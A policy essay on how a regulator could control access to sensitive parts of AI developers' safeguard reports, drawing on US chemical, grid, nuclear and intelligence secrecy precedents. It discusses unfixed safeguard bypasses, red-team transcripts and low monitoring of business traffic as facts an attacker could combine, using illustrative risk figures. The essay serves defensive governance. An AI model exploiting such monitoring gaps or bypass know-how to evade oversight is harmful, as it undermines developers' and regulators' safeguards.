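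A regulator could reduce the number of readers further by testing the bypass before telling anyone. One of the few people already authorised to read item 5 could try it on each rival's public model. If it worked, the regulator could give the method to one or two named engineers at that company and ask them to report when they had blocked it. Developers whose models resisted the bypass should still get a general warning about the type of weakness, because a small variation might succeed. TSA's information circulars give similar warnings about threats to aviation. The warning would not have to name the developer that found the problem.

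Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can fix the next version but can't repair copies that people already have. Telling them about the bypass therefore brings less benefit than telling other developers, for the same risk of a leak.

For these few readers, the regulator could also log who opened item 5 and when, a practice DHS called unworkable for SSI. Every holder should have to report a loss promptly, as SSI holders do. The log would narrow the search for the source if the method appeared on a public forum. The developer would need the loss report before then, to decide whether to tighten the classifier and block some harmless requests or suspend the model until it had a fix.

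## Lighter forms of access: chemical plants and the power grid

Even a three-week background check is a lot of effort for someone who needs one moderately sensitive document once. Regulators of chemical plants and the power grid use four simpler measures: a training course, a signed agreement, an expiry date and a reading room.

### Training: the chemical-plant course

From 2007 to 2023, a Department of Homeland Security programme required high-risk chemical plants to assess their own weaknesses and write security plans. When it ended, it covered about 3,200 of the roughly 45,000 US facilities with hazardous chemicals, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 GAO audit. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the programme in its later years.

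The assessments, plans and inspection documents were Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024) lists nine categories, the last covering similar information that the homeland security secretary decides to protect. The duty to protect CVI falls on people with a need to know and on anyone else who receives material they should reasonably recognise as CVI. A journalist with a leaked security plan would therefore have had to protect it, a duty that the aviation rule doesn't clearly impose.

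The rule lets the department require a background check or a non-disclosure agreement, but the standard condition for access was a training course. CISA's *Safeguarding Information Designated as Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2008) made the course compulsory for every reader except in an emergency. People take it online at their own pace and submit their details at the end. CISA reviews the details, then emails successful applicants a certificate and a personal number.

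CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2024) estimates that applying for access takes half an hour, which costs about $51 per person at its wage estimate. In 2022, 14,252 people applied. A vetting system like the NRC's could not handle that many readers at close to that price.

Passing the CVI training course doesn't entitle anyone to a document. CISA's *Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) Authorized User Training* explains that whoever holds the information, or a CISA official, decides for each request whether the requester has a need to know. Under CISA's cover sheet, *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information*, a reader who accepts the attached document also agrees to its handling terms.

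Training prevents careless leaks, such as an engineer emailing a plan to the wrong contractor, and makes it hard for a reader to plead ignorance. It does little against a dishonest reader, who can pass the course as easily as anyone else. The same programme checked about 500,000 people with access to sensitive areas of the plants against the government's terrorist watchlist and identified 13, or one in 38,000. That rate is too low to justify watchlist checks on every reader of a low-risk document, but one such reader could do great harm with an unfixed bypass (item 5).

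An AI rule with the CVI scheme's emergency exception would let a developer send blocking instructions to a company under attack before anyone there had taken a training course. The CVI scheme also excludes records that exist for ordinary business reasons. A chemical inventory is not CVI, even if a plant later copies its figures into a security assessment that is. This keeps the label from spreading through a company's files. But an AI rule with the same limit would protect the classifier settings (item 3) in the safeguard report and not in the engineers' working copy, so it would have to cover that copy by name.

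### What happened to the secrets after the law lapsed

In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years. A motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate on 26 July (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023), and the programme's authority expired two days later. Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023) reported that Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage, arguing that companies already have an incentive to protect dangerous chemicals. Axios expected Congress to renew the programme that September, but three years later GAO still described it as discontinued.

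CISA now describes the CVI rule as "inactive", but it still treats everything it collected before the lapse as CVI. It also still trains new readers who have a need to know, now with a PDF form sent by email. In an earlier version of its 2024 notice, CISA expected about 150 applicants a year if Congress did not renew the programme, compared with 20,000 if it did.

CISA now relies on a general legal provision, 6 USC 652(e)(1)(J), which requires it to protect material it receives from unauthorised disclosure and to use it only for official duties. That provision covers CISA's own conduct and doesn't clearly bind a consultant or former plant manager who kept a copy of a security plan. The civil penalties for leaking come from the inactive rule. CISA could argue that anyone who accepted the cover sheet is still bound by agreement, but the sheet is based on the same rule.

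Protection from FOIA requests also looks weaker. The provision doesn't mention FOIA or exempt any record from it. CISA could probably withhold a plant's own security plan under Exemption 4, because companies keep such plans private. Weaknesses that government inspectors found might not qualify, for the same reason that a bypass discovered by federal testers might not.

From 23 to 26 January 2024, six months after the lapse, an intruder broke into a device connected to the system that still held the plants' submissions. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports no evidence that the intruder took data or got beyond that device, and the stored information was encrypted. But CISA could not rule out access to vulnerability assessments, site security plans and the personal details of people whom the programme had screened. It had never collected those people's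 addresses, so it had to ask the plants to warn them. A scheme that vets the people who read its files also creates a sensitive file about those people. Requiring a short course instead would involve collecting much less personal information.

Oversight has become harder too. GAO could not study the programme's inspection and enforcement figures as it had wanted to, because CISA no longer keeps them in a form that GAO could review. The number of active CISA staff assigned to chemical security fell from 214 at the end of fiscal year 2024 to 52 at the end of fiscal year 2025.

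Congress could avoid much of this in a law on AI safeguard reports. The law should keep FOIA protection and every reader's duties in force for reports already submitted, even if the power to demand new ones expires. It should also require the regulator to delete its copies of items 3 and 5 within a fixed period after a lapse but keep its own findings, so that auditors can still judge its work. Old AI secrets will usually lose their value faster than old chemical ones, because a plant's tanks and fences can stay in place for decades while a developer may replace a model within a year or two. But a bypass that still works on newer models keeps its value.

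### Signed agreements: the power grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, began restricting access to detailed grid documents after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress wrote the practice into law in December 2015, the year after newspapers reported on a leaked analysis of critical substations, by adding section 215A to the Federal Power Act. The section exempts Critical Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) from FOIA and bars state and local authorities from releasing it under their own public-records laws.

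Under FERC's rule, 18 CFR 388.113, information about existing or proposed infrastructure can qualify for protection if it gives specific engineering, vulnerability or design details that could help someone plan an attack. The general location of a power line does not qualify. A company that wants protection must explain how the information meets the criteria, mark the relevant portions, and propose and justify how long protection should last. Where feasible, FERC must separate the protected passages so that it can release the rest.

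Grid operators can get CEII about their own facilities without a formal request. Other people, including researchers, consultants and campaigners, apply to FERC's CEII coordinator. They must identify themselves and explain:

- what task depends on the information, and why they can't do it without access;
- whether other available information would serve the same purpose;
- how long they will need the information;
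- whether they need it for a particular FERC proceeding.

The coordinator weighs the applicant's need against the document's sensitivity. Successful applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement that requires them to use the information only for the stated purpose, store it securely and discuss it only with other authorised recipients.

The agreement links every copy to a named person and a purpose, which discourages casual sharing and gives FERC a starting point for investigating a leak. But FERC learns little about the applicant's character or past, and the agreement doesn't bind a third party who obtains the document. The statute requires sanctions for officials and government agents who knowingly and wilfully disclose CEII without authorisation, but outside readers are bound mainly by the agreement.

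Applicants have to justify their need for a document before reading it, as opponents of a nuclear licence do. Unlike those opponents, they don't need to send fingerprints, prove technical expertise or be involved in a licensing case.

Someone who disputes a CEII designation can sue in a federal trial court, where the judge must examine the documents in private to decide whether any part is mislabeled. That is a stronger check than the appeals-court review of aviation designations. The ordinary process is harder for outsiders to judge, because neither the statute nor the rule requires FERC to publish how many people apply, how many it refuses or how long they wait. An AI regulator should publish these figures, which would reveal nothing about any safeguard.

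### Expiry dates

A CEII designation lasts at most five years unless FERC or the energy secretary renews it. FERC can end it sooner if the information could no longer be used to harm the grid. When a designation expires, the document loses its special protection from FOIA but does not automatically become public, since another exemption may still apply.

The main benefit of an expiry date is that the restriction lapses if officials do nothing. A CEII document loses its protection unless someone decides it still qualifies, whereas Nuclear Safeguards Information stays restricted by default. This matters for any label that can hide embarrassing information as well as dangerous information, and FERC has treated even the names of utilities that broke security rules as CEII.

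Someone must track expiry dates and review each document before its designation runs out. A regulator with thousands of documents and few staff may renew them in batches without reading them closely, or let protection lapse on something dangerous. Requiring a new written reason for each renewal would help prevent careless renewals, and automatically warning the developer some weeks before expiry would help prevent dangerous lapses.

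Five years is much too long for most AI safeguards. A developer may replace its classifier several times in that period, so protection for item 3 and the monitoring figures (item 7) might last six months and then need renewal. For item 5, the regulator should review the label within days of the fix.

### Reading rooms: chemical accident scenarios

Plants that hold large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals must file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under the Clean Air Act. The plans include accident scenarios that estimate how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach and how many people live within that distance. Congress wanted neighbours to have this information. In the late 1990s, when the EPA considered putting the plans online, the FBI and the chemical industry warned that terrorists could search a national database for the plants where an attack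 would kill the most people.

Congress responded in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The act temporarily exempted the scenarios from FOIA while the government assessed the risks and wrote rules for access. Those rules, 40 CFR part 1400, provide for at least 50 federal reading rooms around the country. Visitors must show government photo identification and sign in. They can read paper copies and take notes, but they can't photocopy the pages or remove them.

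Each person can read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the United States, plus those for plants near their home or workplace. They don't have to give a reason. The rules also provide for a computer service that tells people whether an address might be affected by an accident, without showing them the scenario.

The monthly limit makes it slow to rebuild the national database. The programme covers roughly 12,000 plants, so one person reading ten a month would need about a hundred years. A hundred people would need only one year, and ordinary visitors may share their notes, because the act's penalties apply to officials and approved researchers. The limit therefore works best against an individual or small group that wants to compare many targets quickly, and it doesn't protect a plant that someone has already chosen.

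The drawbacks fall mainly on the public. A resident may have to travel a long way and take time off work to read a few pages. A researcher would find it almost impossible to compare enough plants to learn whether those in poor districts have worse scenarios. The rooms need staff, and visitors must show identification, which may deter a plant's own workers.

A limit on the number of companies would not help with AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a visitor could read about all of them in one month. The limit should apply to the material that becomes dangerous in bulk. For red-team transcripts (item 4), the limit might be five a month, so that nobody could quickly collect enough examples to build an automated attack. A single transcript of a working bypass would still be too dangerous for a reading room, since a visitor could copy the key passage by hand.

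### Matching the devices to the eight items

The readers in this table are people outside the pool of vetted reviewers, such as academics, journalists and customers.

| Item | Suitable device | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model | Signed agreement for the details | The reader states a research purpose; protection ends after a year unless renewed |
| 2. Protective layers | None needed | Public from the start |
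| 3. Classifier settings | Expiry date only | Outsiders get no access while the settings are in use |
| 4. Red-team effort and results | Reading room for transcripts of attacks that no longer work | A monthly limit and no copying; totals are public |
| 5. Unfixed bypass | None is strong enough | The regulator reviews the label as soon as the developer fixes the bypass |
| 6. Fixed bypass | Signed agreement and expiry date | The regulator first checks whether it works on other developers' models |
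| 7. Monitoring and response time | Training for business customers | Each customer sees only the figures for its own traffic |
| 8. Argument about remaining risk | Reading room for a fuller version than the public one | The developer removes passages that would help someone find or use item 5 |

Training suits item 7 because each customer needs only a small part of it and has a commercial reason to keep that part private. Item 6 needs a signed agreement because the reader will learn a method that might work elsewhere. Item 8 is meant to let any interested person follow the reasoning, so readers should not have to state why they need it.

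One person could use several of these forms of access. A researcher might sign an agreement for item 6, then visit a reading room for the fuller version of item 8, and learn more from the two together than either office intended. The regulator should therefore keep one record of what each person has read and check it before approving the next request.

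## Judging when harmless facts become sensitive together

A record of what each person has read can catch dangerous combinations of restricted documents. It does not help with the facts that a scheme publishes, which anyone can combine with each other and with other public information. US agencies have long argued that they may withhold a harmless-looking fact because an enemy could combine it with others, an argument lawyers call the mosaic theory. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, considers the theory uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but notes that people usually offer it as an argument in disputes over information.

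### How US courts came to accept the argument

In the 1970s, 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued the National Security Agency (NSA) and others for intercepting their international messages without warrants. Agencies such as the FBI had given the NSA the names of about 1,200 Americans to search for. The plaintiffs needed to know whether the NSA had acquired their messages, and they argued that a yes or no would not reveal the agency's methods.

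In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., called that argument naive and explained what an outsider could infer. A foreign organisation that had written to several of the plaintiffs could compare the government's yes and no answers and work out which circuits the NSA monitored. The names would also show what interested US intelligence. The judges compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces, and held that courts owe the government "utmost deference" on military secrets. The trial court had ordered the government to answer for one of the two surveillance programmes because so much about it was already public, but the appeals court reversed that order.

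The U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a FOIA request in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The request concerned MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on brainwashing and interrogation. The CIA refused to name the researchers or some of the 80 institutions where they had worked. The Court allowed it to withhold the institutions as well as the researchers, because someone who knew the programme could often work out the researcher from the institution. The CIA had already named the institutions that did not object, but the Court held that this did not oblige it to name the rest.

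The FBI tested the idea on its own files around 1980. *Operation Mosaic*, a records request on the site MuckRock, describes an exercise with documents the bureau had already released. The FBI concluded that someone could combine them to reveal protected facts, such as an informant's identity. This is the most direct evidence for the argument, but it is hard to check. An appeals court found that the FBI had not adequately explained how it handled a request for its records on the mosaic theory, according to the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2019).

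### The rule on compilations

The written rule for classified information is narrower than the language of these cases. President Obama's (2009) *Executive Order 13526* allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an additional association or relationship that the individual items do not. That association or relationship must also meet the ordinary standards for classification, which include damage that the official can identify or describe. NASA's version, *§ 1203.302*, adds that a compilation consists of unclassified items that already exist.

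In the invented safeguard report, the red-team totals (item 4) and the monitoring figures (item 7) could meet a similar test. The totals work out to a thousand hours of work per bypass found, and an attacker who expected to be suspended within hours might not begin such a long search. The monitoring figures show that the developer does not monitor most business traffic. Together, the two items suggest that a patient group could search for a bypass through a business customer with a good chance of staying unnoticed, which neither item reveals by itself.

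By contrast, the list of protective layers (item 2) and the red-team totals do not form a compilation in this sense. They appear in the same report and concern the same safeguards, but reading them together reveals no new relationship that an attacker could use.

### Pozen's objection and the closed hearings

David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, wrote a critique of the mosaic theory for the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. As he explained in WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, the theory has no natural limit, because almost any fact can become more dangerous when combined with other facts. It is also nearly impossible to rebut, since the government need only claim that unknown adversaries might use the information in unknown ways. Pozen therefore expected agencies to turn to it when their other grounds were weak.

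Pozen knew of only one FOIA case that the government had lost on a mosaic argument. A reporter, Gerstein, had asked for summary statistics on how often the FBI used search warrants without immediately telling their targets. The court did its own analysis and ordered the release. Pozen acknowledged that the government wins most national-security cases anyway, so its record on mosaic claims doesn't prove that judges are unusually deferential to them.

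His worst example came from the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government barred the press and public from all deportation hearings in cases it labelled "special interest". It argued that details from many hearings, taken together, could show terrorists how to avoid detection. Newspapers sued in Michigan and New Jersey, and two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about six weeks apart.

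In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), the Sixth Circuit held that the blanket closure violated the public's First Amendment right of access. The court accepted that the government had a compelling interest in preventing terrorism, as the Department of Justice's *Statement of Barbara Comstock, Director of Public Affairs* (2002) pointed out. But the closure rule was too broad and did not require case-specific findings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. Ashcroft*.

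In *North Jersey Media Group, Inc. v. Ashcroft* (2002), the Third Circuit upheld the closure by two votes to one. Chief Judge Edward Becker called the FBI's reasoning "speculative" and impossible to weigh objectively, but would not "lightly second-guess" it, according to The Nation's *Letter From Newark*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2003, so the conflict between the two rulings remained.

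In his Nation article, a journalist involved in the case pointed out a practical flaw in the closure. After one secret hearing, the detainee's lawyer lawfully told him all about it. If a lawyer can describe a hearing afterwards, closing the courtroom protects much less than the government's argument assumed.

### The case for deferring to the agency

The Supreme Court gave three reasons for deference in *Sims*. The CIA's director is familiar with "the whole picture", while a judge sees only the disputed documents. Publicly explaining why a fact is sensitive may give an adversary useful information. People who supply information in confidence may stop if they think a court will later disclose their identity.

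Each reason applies to some extent to AI safeguards. Someone who reads one passage of a safeguard report may not know what the rest reveals, and a detailed public explanation of the danger in items 4 and 7 would give an attacker the plan. Developers might also write less candid reports if they expected a regulator to publish them.

But a developer has a weaker claim to deference than the CIA's director, whom Congress had made responsible for protecting intelligence sources. It has a commercial reason to call an embarrassing number sensitive, and it sees only its own reports. A regulator that reads several developers' reports has a better claim, because it can spot sensitive combinations across companies. It can also hear a developer's explanation in private, as the judge in *Halkin* did by reading secret affidavits and hearing secret testimony before ruling.

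Whether a combination of facts is sensitive also depends on the expected attacker. *Halkin* and *Sims* concerned foreign intelligence services, which employ people to assemble fragments. The threat model in the invented report (item 1) covers lone attackers and small criminal groups, who have less time and skill to do this. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that these attackers will notice every possible combination, although a researcher or journalist could find one and publish it.

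A later FOIA case shows how a judge can accept some mosaic claims and reject others. US law sometimes lets the FBI respond as though it had no records, for example to protect an informant. Ryan Shapiro and other requesters asked for the notes that FBI staff made while answering earlier requests, which might reveal when the bureau had used this power. The FBI first claimed protection for all such notes on investigative files from the previous 25 years. Judge Randolph Moss rejected that claim as an attempt to "amass a haystack in which to hide" the few sensitive notes. In one recent year, the Justice Department had used the power 145 times in over 60,000 requests.

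The FBI then limited its claim to notes on 42 of its responses to Shapiro. Moss accepted this narrower claim in *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* (2017), decided in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, because the notes could reveal the FBI's priorities when read alongside Shapiro's many related requests on animal-rights extremism. He stressed that the result would be the same for any requester, since the risk depended on the information already public. He also accepted in principle that the FBI's file numbers might let people map where it investigated particular crimes, but he wanted more evidence before allowing it to withhold them.

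### The nine substations and the hydrogen bomb

In March 2014, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an unpublished analysis by FERC, the grid regulator, had found that attackers could cause a coast-to-coast blackout by disabling nine of the country's roughly 55,000 substations on a hot summer day. The newspaper did not name the nine. The Energy Department's inspector general later concluded that FERC should have classified at least one staff presentation on the grid when it was created.

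Anyone can see a substation from the road, but the dangerous fact was which stations an attacker would have to disable together. The FBI had a similar concern when it opposed an online database of chemical accident scenarios. But FERC's list of stations also depended on its own modelling, so it was more than a collection of existing facts. Under NASA's definition, officials would have to protect the list as new information. If an AI reviewer concludes that the unfixed bypass (item 5) works best through one particular kind of customer, the regulator should likewise judge that conclusion as a separate fact.

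Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, which a judge stopped *The Progressive* from printing in 1979, was closer to a true compilation. Morland worked from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that it could restrict even public information if the assembled result was dangerous enough. Judge Robert Warren found that parts of the article were not in the public domain and that it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide.

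Warren was right to ask how much the article would add to what was already available, but he relied on the government's incomplete account of what was public. During the case, a researcher found a detailed weapons report that the government had declassified by mistake. It was on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The government's lawsuit also helped confirm that Morland had much of the design right.

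### What a fact adds for an attacker

Warren's question can be turned into a test. Let K be everything an attacker can already learn, including what they can discover by using the model. Let p(K) be the chance that a typical attacker from the threat model succeeds with that knowledge. The marginal risk of publishing item A is p(K + A) − p(K), and the marginal risk of publishing items A and B together is p(K + A + B) − p(K). The items create compilation risk if the marginal risk of publishing both is larger than the sum of their separate marginal risks.

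The figures below are invented. The starting assumption is that 20 in every 1,000 attackers would get serious help from the model before the scheme published anything.

| Item published by itself | Successes per 1,000 attackers | Added by the item |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model, in outline | 20 | 0 |
| 2. Protective layers | 20 | 0 |
| 3. Classifier settings | 60 | 40 |
| 4. Red-team totals | 21 | 1 |
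| 5. Unfixed bypass | 300 | 280 |
| 6. Fixed bypass | 24 | 4 |
| 7. Monitoring and response time | 25 | 5 |
| 8. Argument about remaining risk, without protected passages | 20 | 0 |

Item 2 adds nothing because users can already discover the layers. This doesn't mean that the layers are useless to an attacker, only that publishing the list makes no difference. The pairs are more revealing:

| Pair | Separate additions, summed | Added by publishing both | Difference |
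|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 and 7 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 and 7 | 285 | 430 | 145 |
| 3 and 5 | 320 | 290 | −30 |

The negative figure for items 3 and 5 means they overlap. An attacker with a working bypass gains little from also knowing how the classifier is set.

Suppose the regulator allows a public summary to add at most 10 successes per 1,000. Items 4 and 7 each pass alone, but together they add 15, so the regulator needs to withhold only one. It should publish the red-team totals, because readers need them to judge how hard the developer looked for weaknesses, and keep the monitoring figures restricted. It could also score the two monitoring figures separately. Most of the danger comes from disclosing the low coverage of business traffic, so the six-hour response time might be safe to publish.

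The limit has to apply to the whole summary. If it applied to each item, a developer could publish a long series of facts that were each under the limit, and the total could become very large. The limit should also depend on the harm at stake. A scheme covering biological weapons would need a much lower limit, because one successful attack could kill many people.

Nobody can measure these chances to within one in a thousand. If a reviewer thought that publishing items 4 and 7 together added only 2 to their separate effects, the total would be 8 and both could be public. By contrast, the decisions about items 2 and 5 would be the same even with very different estimates. For borderline items, reviewers should give a best guess and a range, and explain what would change their estimate.

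Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Eight facts have 247 combinations of two or more, and a real report may contain hundreds. Reviewers can start with the questions an attacker would ask, such as which route is least watched, and look for facts that help to answer them. They could also repeat the FBI's exercise on a small scale. A tester who has not read the restricted report would spend a few days with the draft summary and public sources, trying to work out what the developer had left out. If the tester succeeded, reviewers would know which facts to reconsider, though a failure would not prove that the summary is safe.

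### Keeping the test honest

A developer could still use invented-looking numbers to justify whatever it wanted to withhold. The regulator can make this harder by asking for more than the name, date and expected harm that should accompany every restriction. For item 7, the record might contain the following:

| Entry | Content for item 7 |
|---|---|
| The inference | An attacker could search for a bypass through business customers for about a thousand hours with little risk of suspension |
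| The public sources | The red-team totals in the summary; the developer's public description of its business service |
| The date and the person responsible | The day of the decision, with a named official and the estimate |
| When to repeat the judgement | When the developer monitors more business traffic, replaces the model or changes the summary, or when another developer publishes similar figures |

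Naming the inference answers Pozen's main objection, because a reviewer can test a specific claim but not a general warning about unknown adversaries. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia asked for something similar in *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1983), when it criticised the CIA for not explaining how some deleted words, alone or in context, would reveal the information the agency wanted to protect. *Sims* later gave agencies more discretion, partly because an explanation can itself reveal information. An AI regulator can deal with this by restricting the full record and letting cleared reviewers challenge it.

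The record has to name the public sources that the attacker would combine, with enough detail for a reviewer to find them. A developer that can't name any is claiming only that some unknown fact might make item 7 dangerous. Reviewers should also search for sources the developer missed, as the defence did in the *Progressive* case. If the coverage figure is already in a contract that the developer has posted online, withholding it from the summary doesn't keep it from an attacker.

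A risk estimate applies to the day it was made, and later disclosures can make it out of date. Now that the red-team totals are public, the starting figure is 21, and publishing the monitoring figures (item 7) would raise it to 35. Item 7 therefore adds 14 instead of 5. A later reviewer who saw only the original estimate would think item 7 was safe to publish.

The judgement needs repeating when other companies publish, because their publications can change the result in either direction. Suppose this developer had published its monitoring figures and withheld its red-team totals, and a rival with a similar model then disclosed that its testers needed about a thousand hours per bypass. An attacker could use the rival's figure instead, so keeping item 4 secret would no longer protect much. The developer couldn't take back the monitoring figures, but it could start monitoring more business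 traffic. A publication can also make secrecy pointless. The government dropped its case over Morland's article after another newspaper printed similar material.

The regulator is the best body to watch for these changes, since a developer has little reason to report that its secret has become harmless. The regulator can keep a shared list of public sources on AI safeguards and check new entries against the records of every developer it oversees.

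## Writing a public version beside the restricted one

Once reviewers have decided which facts to withhold, someone has to write a public version that makes sense without them. Deleting the protected passages from the restricted report is the quickest method, but it tends to leave gaps where readers would look for evidence. Intelligence agencies, auditors and the NRC have better methods.

### Marking, annexes and tear lines

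Executive Order 13526 requires the author of a classified document to show which portions are classified and at what level. In practice, the author puts a letter before each paragraph, such as U for unclassified or S for Secret. Anyone preparing a public version can start with the U paragraphs.

This works only if authors write with the marks in mind. A paragraph takes the level of the most sensitive fact in it, so one secret sentence keeps the whole paragraph out of the public version. In the invented safeguard report, the response time and the share of business traffic that the developer monitors (both item 7) should be in separate paragraphs. The argument about remaining risk (item 8) should refer to protected facts by number instead of repeating them. Reviewers still have to check the paragraphs left in the public version for compilation risk.

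When only a small part of a document is secret, the same order requires officials to move that part into a classified addendum where practicable. Congress does something similar with intelligence spending. The public act gives legal force to a classified schedule that sets the amount for each programme, and the director of national intelligence must publish the total within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year. Presidents also attach secret annexes to directives, as President Biden did with his October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security.

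Putting restricted material in an annex gives the public a complete text without redactions, but the annex can change what that text means. If a directive forbids something and its annex makes an exception, someone who reads only the directive will misunderstand the rule. A scheme for safeguard reports could put items 3 and 5 in annexes, list each annex by title in the public version, and allow annexes to add detail but not exceptions or different conclusions.

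Intelligence agencies use tear lines for readers who have to act on a report but don't need to know where it came from. Intelligence Community Directive 209 (2012) describes a tear line as a portion that gives the substance of a more sensitive report without identifying its sources or methods. The name comes from a line across the page, where an officer could tear off the shareable part. A report might name an informant and the meeting he attended above the line, while a police force would receive only the text below it, a warning that a group plans to attack railway stations this month.

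The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 wanted agencies to write the most shareable version first and let readers who needed more ask for it. That order is worth copying because a writer who starts with the shareable version has to consider what its readers need, not just what to remove from a finished report. For AI safeguards, a tear line, which separates the shareable text from the restricted text, would suit a regulator's warnings to deployers about an open bypass.

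### Paired audit reports and the NRC's yearly count

Auditors often write two reports on the same audit. The US Government Auditing Standards, which GAO issues, let them send a restricted report to the people who have to fix the problems and publish another without the sensitive details. Auditors must disclose in the public version that they left something out and explain why. They must also consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal improper or illegal practices.

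GAO usually adds to its public versions that both reports had the same objectives and methods, so readers know the auditors asked the same questions in both, even if they can't see all the answers. Readers can give that statement some weight because GAO is independent of the agency it audits. A developer that writes both versions of its own safeguard report isn't independent, so an outsider has to compare the two.

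The NRC's reports on its security inspections show that a public version can be informative with numbers alone. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the NRC to evaluate security at nuclear plants, including through mock attacks at least every three years, and to report the results to Congress each year in classified and unclassified versions. The public version gives the number of inspections, the number of findings and violations by severity, and how often the guards failed to protect the equipment the mock attackers targeted. It leaves out which plants did badly, what was wrong with their defences and how the attackers got through.

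The severity figures are deliberately coarse. The NRC normally grades inspection findings green, white, yellow or red, with red the most serious, but its public security report groups the last three as "greater than green". Readers can see whether these findings are becoming more common, but not whether a given one is moderate or very serious.

Publishing counts without naming the plants protects them because there are more than 50 sites. An attacker who learns that guards somewhere failed a mock attack still has to find out where. But there are only a few frontier developers, and an attacker could try all their public models in an afternoon. An AI regulator could still publish totals and two severity bands, but it couldn't rely on the developer's anonymity to protect an unfixed bypass, so it would have to withhold the method.

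### The influenza papers of 2011

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which laboratories use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers.

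In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The omitted details would go to those with a legitimate need, such as laboratories that watch for dangerous flu strains. The journals were willing to consider this if the government set up a way to deliver the details.

No system existed for sharing the full details only with approved scientists, and the government did not manage to build one. Officials would have had to decide which scientists around the world qualified, check them and bind them to secrecy under many countries' laws. Any copy held by a federal agency would have been open to a FOIA request, and export controls complicated sending the details abroad. About twenty experts convened by the World Health Organization in Geneva in February 2012 preferred to publish both papers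 in full after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to set up restricted access quickly.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

The missing delivery system was only one reason for the reversal. The revised papers also clarified how dangerous the viruses were, and some members had become more convinced that the details would help surveillance. But the board had recommended a restricted version before anyone knew who would hold it or who could read it. Fouchier had also described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, months before the board gave its advice.

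Fewer people need to read a safeguard report than a paper on pandemic flu, so an AI regulator has an easier job. The regulator should still have vetted readers and secure storage ready before it asks a developer to remove anything. Otherwise the people who need item 5 won't get it, and pressure to publish everything will grow.

### What the AI laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 has the clearest rule on what a published AI document may leave out. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

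In the published version, the developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years. For item 5, a suitable entry might read: "We have removed half a page on how one bypass works, because the method still succeeds on the released model."

The act doesn't require anyone to compare the two versions when the developer publishes. The five-year rule mainly helps an investigator who already suspects something. The act does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A summary containing only true sentences could probably violate that rule if its omissions misled readers. But the act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident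 causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Much of the harm a lone attacker could do with the invented model would fall below that threshold.

Ziosi counts New York and Illinois among the states that have adopted similar frameworks. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, went further than California's law on this point. It would have required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and allowed the attorney general and the state's homeland security division to request a copy with redactions only where federal law required them. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's Senate Bill 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

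Developers sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) voluntarily, as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office unredacted access to a report on each covered model. They publish a summary only if, and as far as, it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which means large-scale harm from the most capable models. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the protections at a high level. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken those protections or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code doesn't require them to mark or explain each removal.

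The necessity condition gives developers a lot of discretion. The August 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for developers that want to follow the Code, includes a promise to publish summaries "as necessary". A developer could adopt that wording and publish almost nothing.

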